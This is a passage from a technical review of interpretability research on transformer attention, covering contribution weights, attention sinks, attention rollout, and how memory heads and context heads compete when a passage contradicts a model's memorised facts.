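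The measure differed most from the attention weights for the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that the separator receives very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues found a possible explanation for how this works. The more attention the separator received, the shorter its vector was, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 among ordinary words.

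Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and almost none with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduced the contribution of words such as "the" by giving them short vectors, which a heat-map of the weights wouldn't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the norm-based measure matched source words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

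### Adding direction

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, but a norm-based measure credits both. Cunningham and Cirone take direction into account by asking how much of the output lies along each weighted vector. Their contribution weight is

$$c_{t,j} = \frac{\langle o_t,\, a_{t,j}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_t\|^2} = a_{t,j} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_t\|} \cdot \cos(o_t, \tilde v_j)$$

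where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product. The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the projected value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contribution weights of one head at one position add up to 1.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B, and the vectors have two entries. The output is (0.08, 0.4), which has length 0.408.

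| | Token A | Token B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Projected value vector | (0.1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Weighted vector | (0.08, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Length relative to the output | 0.245 | 4.903 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.196 | 0.981 |
| Contribution weight | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Token A has four times the attention of token B but makes up about 4% of the output.

Contribution weights can also be negative or greater than 1. If a head puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the output is (0.2, 0) and the contribution weights are 3 and −2. The second token's contribution cancels most of the first's. These weights are not shares in the usual sense, and they become very large when the output is close to zero.

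A second version of the measure compares each weighted vector with the combined output of all heads in the layer. The weights then add up to 1 over all heads and positions together, so a head with a tiny output gets a small share of the total. With attention mass, each head's weights add up to 1 and every head counts equally in the average, even if it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Removal tests

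Cunningham and Cirone compared four measures: the attention weight, the weight times the vector's length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the size of the contribution weight. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on school maths problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. For each measure, they ranked the tokens in every head and set the projected value vectors of the highest or lowest fraction to zero. They recorded the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. If a measure is good, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing the bottom ones should raise it very little.

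The contribution weight did best and the plain attention weight worst. Multiplying by vector length helped, dividing by the output's length helped a little more, and including direction helped most. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on multiple-choice and reading tests at higher removal rates when the contribution weight was used to choose which tokens to drop.

In their main test, Cunningham and Cirone protected attention sinks from removal, identifying them by their resemblance to the marker at the start of the text. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, whereas deleting those with the highest contribution weights made them collapse more gradually. They count this against attention because it ranked structural tokens as the most critical. But their test treats greater damage as evidence of a better measure,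 and by that rule attention would have done better. Protecting the sinks is reasonable for finding out which content words matter, but the ranking of the four measures then applies only to content words.

The test also favors the contribution weight, since it erases the vectors whose length and direction the formula uses. It measures how well a model predicts whole texts, so it doesn't show which token supplied a particular answer.

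In a regression on Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights among tokens after the first, while the product of attention weight and cosine explained 83%. When the first token was included, attention weight alone explained less than 6%. Attention weights are therefore a moderate guide to what ordinary tokens contribute, but a very poor one once sinks are included.

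Even a complete explanation of a head's output would not explain the answer, because most of that output may have no bearing on the choice between "Rome" and "Paris". The contribution weight measures only a token's part in the output. In the example above, suppose the logit of "Rome" depends only on the output's first entry. Token A then supplies everything this head adds directly to that logit, despite a contribution weight of 0.04, and token B supplies nothing.

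### Attention sinks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, review more than 200 studies of sinks. They count a token as a sink only if it receives high attention but contributes little to the meaning or the task. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token receives the highest attention weight in 98% of heads. Strong delimiters and words with little meaning can also be sinks. Some of these may appear inside a passage, so excluding the first token doesn't always remove sinks from the attention mass on a source.

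The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token in the text is relevant to the query. If the weight then goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero and leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. On this view the sink is passive, and attending to it effectively turns the head off. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator fit this explanation.

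Cunningham and Cirone found the same mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but had an average contribution of 0.142. (Their table gives identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) But they dispute that sinks are passive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' value vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. The sink's vector therefore points somewhat against the direction the others share.

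Cunningham and Cirone then shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, which indicates that the vector affects the model's predictions. They suggest that small weights on hundreds of irrelevant tokens add up, because those tokens' vectors point in partly the same direction, and that the sink cancels this unwanted sum.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two views differ. Let the other tokens' average value be 1, and let the sink receive a weight of $\alpha$. If the sink's value is 0, the head's output is $1-\alpha$, which reaches zero only when the sink gets all the attention. If the sink's value is −0.2, the output is $(1-\alpha) - 0.2\alpha = 1 - 1.2\alpha$, which reaches zero at $\alpha \approx 0.83$ and falls to −0.2 at $\alpha = 1$. Real sinks' value vectors point only partly opposite to those of the other tokens,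 so they can't cancel everything, but Cunningham and Cirone found that the output was smallest when the sink's weight was well below 1.

In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) report similar geometry in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary token's, and its median cosine with other tokens' vectors was between −0.1 and −0.2. They also sorted heads into three classes by the position that most often made the largest contribution. In one class this position was the sink, so even a short vector can dominate a head's output when its weight is large enough.

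The opposing direction is well supported because it appears in several model families. It is less certain that sinks serve to suppress other content. The rise in perplexity shows that the models depend on the sink's value vector, but a model trained with this vector could do worse without it for other reasons, such as later layers receiving inputs unlike those in training.

Researchers define "attention sink" differently. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, score each token by the average attention it receives from later positions, and train a classifier to predict from the highest scores whether an answer is a hallucination. They found that the classifier depended mostly on tokens that combined high attention with long value vectors, which can dominate a head's output. They note that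 this doesn't establish a causal link. Some of these tokens might not count as sinks under the survey's definition, which requires a small contribution.

### Sinks in images

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens, and a few of these can act as sinks too. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten such models on questions about small details in large images, where a box marks the object in question. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the box that received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention within the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, sinks received a substantial part of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest.

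The table shows how much of the attention within the image went to the sinks in that layer, and how long the sum of their weighted vectors was relative to the head's whole output. The last column compares the output's direction with and without the sinks, where 1 means no change.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Length of sinks' contribution relative to output | Cosine of output with and without sinks |
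| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, sinks received 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but supplied only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output's length. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the attention shares exclude text while the output includes it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first text token alone received about 0.74 of the question's attention. If that holds in the layer shown, the image received at most 0.26, and sinks with 0.70 of the image's share would have less than a fifth of all attention.

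Other evidence supports the conclusion more directly. In these four models, the sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. Zhang and colleagues also changed the keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention. This mainly changed the attention map. The most attended image token was never inside the box before the edit, but was inside it for 16 to 72% of images afterwards. Accuracy shifted by at most three percentage points, and next-token probabilities barely changed. The freed attention went to the sink in the text rather than to the object.

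The edit worked because the keys of visual sinks point in the same direction as the text sink's key once the average image key is subtracted. When Zhang and colleagues gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens took 91 to 97% of the attention within the image. A few tokens can therefore attract nearly all of this attention without showing anything relevant to the question.

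The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers use a sliding window, so a position can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens and can't reach the text sink. Image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths and supply most of the head's output, so removing them changes the output's direction considerably. The length of their contribution relative to the output can exceed 1 because other tokens partly cancel it. The remaining three of the ten models had only weak sinks, which received at most 0.16 of the attention within the image and contributed at most 0.03 of the output's length. An attention map alone therefore doesn't show whether a bright spot far from the relevant object is important or almost irrelevant, since this differs between models.

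### Mixing across layers

In the first layer, each attention weight applies to a vector that comes from one word and its position. From the second layer on, a head attends to vectors that earlier layers have changed. This is how "Rome" could reach the final position through "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower example, while the heat-map showed attention only to "Tower".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace such routes back to the input. They average the attention weights of layer $l$ over its heads to get a matrix $W_l$ with one row for each position. Since each position also keeps its previous vector in the residual stream, they mix this matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the layers together:

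$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

An entry of $R$ estimates how much of an input token has reached a given position by the last layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that this estimate comes from multiplying the weights along each path from the input token to the final vector, then adding up the products.

Take three positions, "Rome" in the passage, "Tower" in the question and the final position. In layer 1, "Rome" attends only to itself, "Tower" gives 0.8 to "Rome" and 0.2 to itself, and the final position gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the three in order. In layer 2, the final position gives 0.1 to "Rome", 0.8 to "Tower" and 0.1 to itself. Halving these weights and adding 0.5 for each position's own vector leaves three paths from "Rome" to the final position:

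- directly in layer 2, 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- through "Tower", 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- directly in layer 1, after which the final position keeps it, 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03

The total is 0.24, compared with a weight of 0.1 on the layer-2 attention map, and most of it arrived through "Tower".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the input words by how much blanking out each one changed the probability of the correct answer, then compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. The average rank correlation for plain attention was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. For rollout it was 0.71 in the last layer. Attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest possible flow from each word, reached 0.70 but needs much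 more computation.

The improvement nearly vanished on a second model, a small version of BERT that classified the sentiment of reviews. In the last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for plain attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema had no benchmark in which relevance was independent of the model, and that they compared their methods only with plain attention. The first complaint matters little for faithfulness, which concerns what this model relied on. The second is more serious, because beating plain attention in late layers is not hard.

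Rollout works less well in models that generate text. Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens have more paths to the output, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that both of their methods favour them. Sinks make this bias much worse. Suppose every position gives the first token 0.7 of its attention in every layer, roughly the average that Cunningham and Cirone found. Rollout halves this to 0.35, so each layer leaves the other tokens with 65% of what they had. After ten layers they have about 1.3% between them, and rollout attributes nearly everything to the first token, which contributes little.

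The method also ignores the length and direction of value vectors, and it assumes that attention and the residual stream always count equally. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* proposes another measure, which Cunningham and Cirone describe as scoring each token by the distance between its projected value vector and the output. They object that a distance can't distinguish a vector that supports the output from one that opposes it.

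### Whether weights and words can be identified

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) examines whether a head's attention weights are the only ones that could have produced its output, and whether a vector in a later layer still corresponds to the word at its position.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the projected value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. A heat-map would highlight the first two tokens in one case and only the third in the other, but the rest of the network receives the same vector. Alternative weights with the same output always exist when every token has some weight and there are at least two more tokens than entries in a value vector. In Abnar and Zuidema's small transformer, each head's value vectors have 16 entries, so a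 sentence of 18 tokens is long enough.

To remedy this, *On Identifiability in Transformers* proposes effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In the example, the first two vectors minus twice the third give zero, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights changes nothing. Removing this component turns both sets of weights into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The two heat-maps are then identical, but they no longer show which tokens the head's queries and keys selected. As with Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, the model also never computed the alternative weights.

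The evidence on the second question is mixed. A learned linear mapping, followed by a search for the nearest input word, could largely recover the identity of the original word from a later vector. But a gradient-based estimate of how much each input token contributes to a later vector found strong mixing between the word's own contribution and that of its context. A late-layer vector at "Tower" can therefore still be recognisable as "Tower" and also carry information from "Rome". Attention to that vector may collect either, and the weight is the same in both cases.

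Norm-based measures, contribution weights and effective attention each describe a single attention step and stop before the next feed-forward layer. Rollout combines the attention layers but skips the feed-forward layers between them. A gradient passes through the feed-forward layers but still divides the credit among the input tokens. If a feed-forward layer at "Tower" adds memorised content that favours "Paris", and a later head copies it to the final position, a contribution weight would credit the position of "Tower". Rollout would divide the credit among the words of the prompt, because each row of $R$ adds up to 1 over those words and has no entry for memorised content.

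## How a memorised answer wins while the model reads the source

This route, in which a head copies memorised content from "Tower", is close to the usual account of how language models recall facts. The passage also contains "Tower", so the attention that a map shows going to the passage can bring in the memorised answer.

### Recall through the subject's name

This account comes largely from two studies. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave a model prompts about facts it had memorised and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer less probable. They then restored the original internal vectors in one place at a time to see which places brought the answer back. Their results pointed to the feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual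 Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that attention heads then extract the fact from the subject's position.

In the Eiffel Tower case, early feed-forward layers would add memorised facts about the tower, including its city, to the residual stream at "Tower". The final position would pick up from the question that the answer should be a city. In a later layer, a head at the final position would attend to "Tower" and copy "Paris" from it.

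Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, tested whether this can happen inside a passage. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early language model, prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", using only countries whose capital the model knew. They then blocked attention from the final position to one part of the prompt at a time, in windows of nine layers, and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed.

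When GPT-2 XL had answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more probable. Blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less probable. The larger GPT-J showed the same trends. So some of the attention to the passage supported an answer that the passage contradicts. If the final position gave "Rome" and "France" a weight of 0.2 each, they would add 0.4 to the attention mass on the passage, even though they had opposite effects on the answer.

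A model can also reach the same answer by a different route. When Jin and colleagues put a true and a false sentence about the capital in the same prompt, GPT-2 XL chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. The final position now seemed to copy "Paris" from the true sentence instead of extracting it from the country's name.

### Two answers in one sum

In the earlier example of competing logits, the heads contributed only to "Rome" and the feed-forward layers only to "Paris". In practice, each probably contributes to both answers. The numbers in this fuller version are also invented.

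| Contribution to the logit | Rome | Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads copying from the passage | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.5 |

"Paris" leads by 1.5, so it gets $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$ of the probability that the two answers share. This could happen even with most of the attention on the passage, because attention weights don't limit how much memory adds to an answer's total. Without the copied content, the totals would be 1.0 and 5.0, and "Paris" would have 98% of the shared probability. Copying from the passage lowered this to 82%, which wasn't enough to change the answer.

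If the heads kept the same attention weights but the vectors they copy from the passage were twice as long, the first row would be 6.0 and 1.0. "Rome" would then lead by 7.0 to 6.0 and get 73%.

The memory row includes feed-forward output and what attention heads extract from the subject's name. Some of those heads may attend to that name in the passage. If they do, part of the attention on the passage counts towards the 5.0 for "Paris".

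Such sums are approximate. Before the last matrix produces the logits, the model divides the whole residual stream by its size, so a vector that makes the stream 25% larger also shrinks memory's contribution from 5.0 to 4.0. Later layers also respond to what earlier layers add. If a head copies "Rome" into the stream, a later feed-forward layer may strengthen or weaken "Rome", and the sum counts that change as the feed-forward layer's contribution even though the passage prompted it. For the same reason, removing a component rarely changes the total by exactly the amount in its row.

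### Heads that favour memory or the passage

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for this competition in individual attention heads. Each of their 62,992 prompts paired a country with a wrong capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, an open family of models. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

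Pythia was more likely to give the memorised capital when the country appeared more often in its training data, and less likely to repeat the city in the false sentence when that city appeared more often. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorised capital more often, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a fact seen more often in training adds more to its answer's logit.

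To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the matrix that produces logits and compared its contributions to the two cities' logits. Some heads consistently favoured the memorised city and others favoured the one in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, they picked one head of each kind from the model's 384 and multiplied that head's value vectors by a constant. A constant of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a negative constant reverses its contribution.

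Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that named the city in the prompt from 26% to 86.2%, and lowered the share that named the memorised capital from 43% to 4%. The attention weights of that head, and of every head in earlier layers, did not change at the point where the model started its answer, so an attention map of those layers would look the same whether the model answered "London" or "Warsaw".

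A factor of −0.7 makes the head suppress the memorised capitals instead of just removing its support for them, so the experiment doesn't show that one head stores or carries most of them. Part of the gain also came from prompts where the model had originally named neither city. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough here, given the evidence that feed-forward layers hold the facts.

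The head also seems to have affected mainly geographical answers, rather than controlling whether the model used memory or the text for all kinds of fact. The tokens it promoted most strongly were largely geographical, and the same adjustment failed on CounterFact, a dataset that covers many other kinds of fact. There, memorised and in-context answers both became less common, and invalid answers became more common.

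Jin and colleagues found heads of both kinds in the later layers of GPT-2 XL and called them memory heads and context heads. They then developed a method for removing groups of these heads and tested it on eight models with the capitals data. Removing context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers based on the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. Unlike a negative multiplier, removal only takes away a head's contribution, so these results are better evidence that memory heads normally support memorised answers and context heads support answers from the passage.

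Both studies mostly used templates and one-word answers. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) used longer passages and three more recent models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their method, AttnLRP, starts from the answer's logit and passes credit backwards through the layers. They took each head's average credit when the model repeated a false answer from a passage and subtracted its average credit when the model answered correctly without a passage. They called the 100 heads with the highest differences in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads.

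Removing in-context heads from Llama-3.1 greatly reduced its ability to answer from a passage, while removing parametric heads did the most harm when there was no passage. Removing random heads had little effect, and heads chosen on one dataset had similar effects when removed on another. Kahardipraja and colleagues also ranked heads by their attention maps, using an existing method for finding heads that retrieve text. They had to remove about 100 of these heads to do as much damage as removing 20 in-context heads. Attention maps identified heads that mattered, but missed many of the most important ones or ranked them too low.

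In another experiment, Kahardipraja and colleagues recorded the outputs of the parametric heads while a model processed a statement about one person, then inserted them while it answered a question about someone else. In their example, after receiving outputs from a statement about Albert Einstein, the model said that the boxer Mike Tyson is a physicist. Across the three models, the answers contained the first person's details 35 to 44% of the time, compared with 7 to 13% for randomly chosen heads. The outputs therefore contain memorised facts in a form the rest of the model can use, though the transfer failed more often than it worked.

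The researchers selected heads that copy from the text, then raised those heads' attention weights on a poem title hidden in an unrelated biography. The models reproduced the title 87 to 97% of the time, compared with 4 to 16% when the researchers did the same to random heads. Attention controlled the output here because the selected heads copy what they attend to.

The same copying heads can help trace an answer to its source. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether an answer's first token came from the passage or from memory, based on how strongly each head promoted that token. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they combined the heads' attention maps using the classifier's weights, the token with the most attention was the true source 84 to 97% of the time. The classifier needed the content of the heads' outputs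 as well as their attention weights. Its training passages also contradicted the facts, so answers could be labelled by source. Those labels aren't available when the passage and memory agree.

### Heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute that each head has only one function, as the names "memory head" and "context head" suggest. They gave Gemma, a small open model from Google, false capitals either in a single sentence, as in the earlier studies, or in a coherent paragraph with made-up supporting evidence. They then removed heads one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the false answer.

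The table shows the four heads whose removal helped the false sentence most. These would be the strongest memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition.

| Head removed (layer, number) | Change with a false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads worked against the false answer when it came in a sentence and supported it when it came in a paragraph. Li and colleagues attribute this to each head's input, which depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. For example, a head that copies a city from wherever it attends could copy "Paris" from the vector at "France" in one prompt and "Rome" from the passage in another.

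Removing parts of whole layers also had inconsistent effects. Li and colleagues removed the attention or feed-forward part of each of the model's 26 layers and looked for removals that made the memorised answer more probable in every setting, including prompts without a conflict. Only six attention parts and one feed-forward part met this test. When the prompt contained the false paragraph, removing almost any part favoured the memorised answer. General damage may partly explain this, since disturbing a model that is nearly certain of the passage's answer can only make it less certain.

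The heads' effects were also not additive. With a false paragraph, Gemma gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of them alone also raised it. One would expect the simple sum of logits to fail in this way, because removing an early head changes the input to later ones.

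Li and colleagues also applied Jin and colleagues' pruning to six kinds of fact, to make models rely more on memory. In one model, the pruning lowered accuracy on prompts without a conflict from 78.1% to 61.2% or 63.5%, depending on the variant, so the removed heads had been helping with recall as well as reading. Li and colleagues' own method uses only heads that help in all settings. It runs the model once and saves those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. Because the copies come from the first run, changes during the second run can't alter them.

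Kahardipraja and colleagues found that removing their in-context heads also made Llama-3.1 worse at answering without a passage. They attribute this to some of those heads processing the question, which the model must do whether the answer comes from a passage or from memory. These heads mattered most in the middle layers, while the heads that copy answers mattered most in later layers.

So the division into two kinds of head usefully describes what heads do on a given set of prompts, but it isn't a fixed property of the heads. Someone who adds up attention only over "context heads" can't assume that those heads will play the same role in other kinds of prompt.

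### Feed-forward layers and unfaithful answers

The studies of attention heads concern where a memorised answer travels. Two later studies directly measure the feed-forward layers of models that write answers based on accurate documents.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. The goal was to detect output statements that contradict the documents or have no support in them. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked such statements.

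They gave each answer two scores. The external context score is meant to measure use of the documents. For each head, one takes the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and compares them with the token being written:

$$E^{(l,h)}_t = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x^{L}_j,\; x^{L}_t\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of selected tokens, and $x^L$ is a token's vector in the last layer. Attention determines which tokens enter the comparison, but the score depends on how similar their content is to the output.

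The parametric knowledge score is meant to measure what a feed-forward layer adds from memory. One converts the residual stream before and after the layer directly into next-token probabilities, as if no later layers existed (a technique called the logit lens), and takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

$$P^{(l)}_t = \text{JSD}\big(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}}\big)$$

Both scores are averages over the tokens of the answer.

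Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. In the later layers, parametric scores were higher on hallucinated answers. The heads whose context scores best separated truthful from hallucinated answers also tended to be copying heads (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46).

Sun and colleagues describe the scores as intuitive proxies, and both have clear weaknesses. The context score measures resemblance, so a memorised answer that happens to match the document would also get a high score. The parametric score measures how much a layer changes the probabilities, but not which answer the layer favours. If a layer moves the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.13, and the reverse change would give the same score. A layer that strengthens an answer copied from the document would therefore appear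 to be adding memorised knowledge.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model attends to relevant parts of the document when it hallucinates. They divided the document into segments, found the one that received the most attention while the model was writing the false statement, and asked GPT-4o whether that segment was relevant to the error. It was in 77.5% of cases. In a second test, the most attended segment contained information from a truthful answer in 65.2% of cases. This test left out answers with above-average parametric scores, so that strong memory was less likely to explain the errors. Both figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, but they suggest, as Sun and colleagues conclude, that the model usually attended to the right segment and failed to use the information in it.

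They also found that replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers made truthful answers less probable, as did multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Similar changes to neighbouring heads and layers lowered the probability less. The tenfold increase shows that too much output from these layers can displace a truthful answer, but an increase that large is far outside normal use. A gentler test removed single feed-forward layers from Llama-2-7B, which scored 5.1% on a measure of bias towards memorised answers on the SQuAD dataset. Removing only the last layer lowered this to 1.2%, removing only the sixteenth lowered it to 2.2%, and removing only the first lowered it to 3.3%, so the effect wasn't confined to late layers.

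To detect hallucinations, Sun and colleagues added up the parametric scores of selected layers, each multiplied by a constant, and subtracted the context scores of selected heads. For each chunk of the answer, a second version finds the document chunk that receives the most attention from it and compares the two with a separate embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as a vector. The table gives the AUC on RAGTruth and on Dolly, another dataset with accurate documents, for two sizes of Llama-2.

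| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 7B | Dolly, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.688 | 0.723 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.842 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.729 | 0.809 | 0.711 | 0.721 |

The token version was slightly better than the best alternative in three of the four columns and worse in the fourth. The chunk version was much better on Dolly. Some of that advantage may come from the embedding model, which compares the answer with the document without using information about how the language model produced it. The results support combining the two kinds of evidence more strongly than they support the exact account of where hallucinations come from.

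Sun and colleagues also looked at truthful answers to questions the model could have answered without the document. These had lower parametric scores than the hallucinated answers. They consider this consistent with earlier work by Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), *From RAGs to Rich Parameters*. Evidently, a model can have memorised an answer without its late feed-forward layers strongly promoting it when a document is present.

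In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, the share of active units in a feed-forward layer, to study Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the model questions from six datasets many times without the accompanying passages and took its most common answer to each. They called that answer unfaithful if GPT-4o and another language model agreed that it contradicted the passage. In layers 20 to 29 of 32, more units were active for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones.

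The answers in both groups of this comparison come from memory by design. Since the passages are accurate, the unfaithful answers are mostly false beliefs and the faithful ones mostly true. The difference in activity might therefore reflect wrong memories more than heavier use of memory.

The intervention is more informative. Huang and colleagues silenced the eight feed-forward layers with the largest differences and gave the model passages that contradicted its memorised answers. They also tried extra training that rewarded the model for answering from the passage. The table shows results averaged over the six datasets.

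| Version of the model | Agreement with the passage's answer | Agreement with the memorised answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight feed-forward layers silenced | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Extra training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Extra training, with attention silenced instead | 68.4% | 6.8% |

Silencing the layers without any training removed over 40% of the memorised answers, which is good evidence that these layers help produce them. The choice of layers also mattered, since memorised answers stayed at 7.2% when Huang and colleagues silenced randomly chosen feed-forward layers and trained the model. But silencing attention instead came within 0.6 percentage points of the best result, so only a small difference supports their conclusion that feed-forward layers play the more central role.

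Silencing these layers raised perplexity on the correct answer from 28 to 262 without the passage, as one would expect if the model had lost access to stored facts. With the passage, perplexity also rose, from 7 to 47, so the model became much less confident even in answers that it could read. These layers apparently also help the model turn a passage into an answer.

### Late feed-forward layers in older and newer models

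Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues find that memorised knowledge enters through feed-forward layers late in the network, which conflicts with Jin and colleagues' findings in GPT-2 XL. When Jin and colleagues set the output of feed-forward layers to zero in windows of five layers, early windows had a large effect and late ones almost none. They also converted each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs at the final position into predictions. The predictions from attention matched the model's eventual answer far more often, mainly in the second half of the network. On their account, feed-forward layers supply the facts early, at the subject's tokens, and attention then carries them to the final position.

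The experiments differ too much to say which account is right in general. Jin and colleagues studied one-word answers about capitals in older models, while the other two studies used newer chat models and ordinary documents. The interventions also differ. If several late layers all strengthen the same memorised answer, removing some of them might change little, but multiplying their output by ten could still do great harm. This redundancy could reconcile the findings of Jin and colleagues with those of Sun and colleagues, but nobody has tested it by running the same interventions on both kinds of model.

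### What makes a model copy from the passage

Findings also differ on the effect of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, attention to "France" in the passage supported the memorised answer. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, found that naming the subject can instead favour the answer in the passage. They studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its own search system. ATLAS reads the passage and question with one stack of layers, the encoder, and writes the answer with another, the decoder. Their example question is "What is the capital of Sweden?"

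| Passage | Does it name Sweden? | Answer and probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Yes | Milan, 0.98 |
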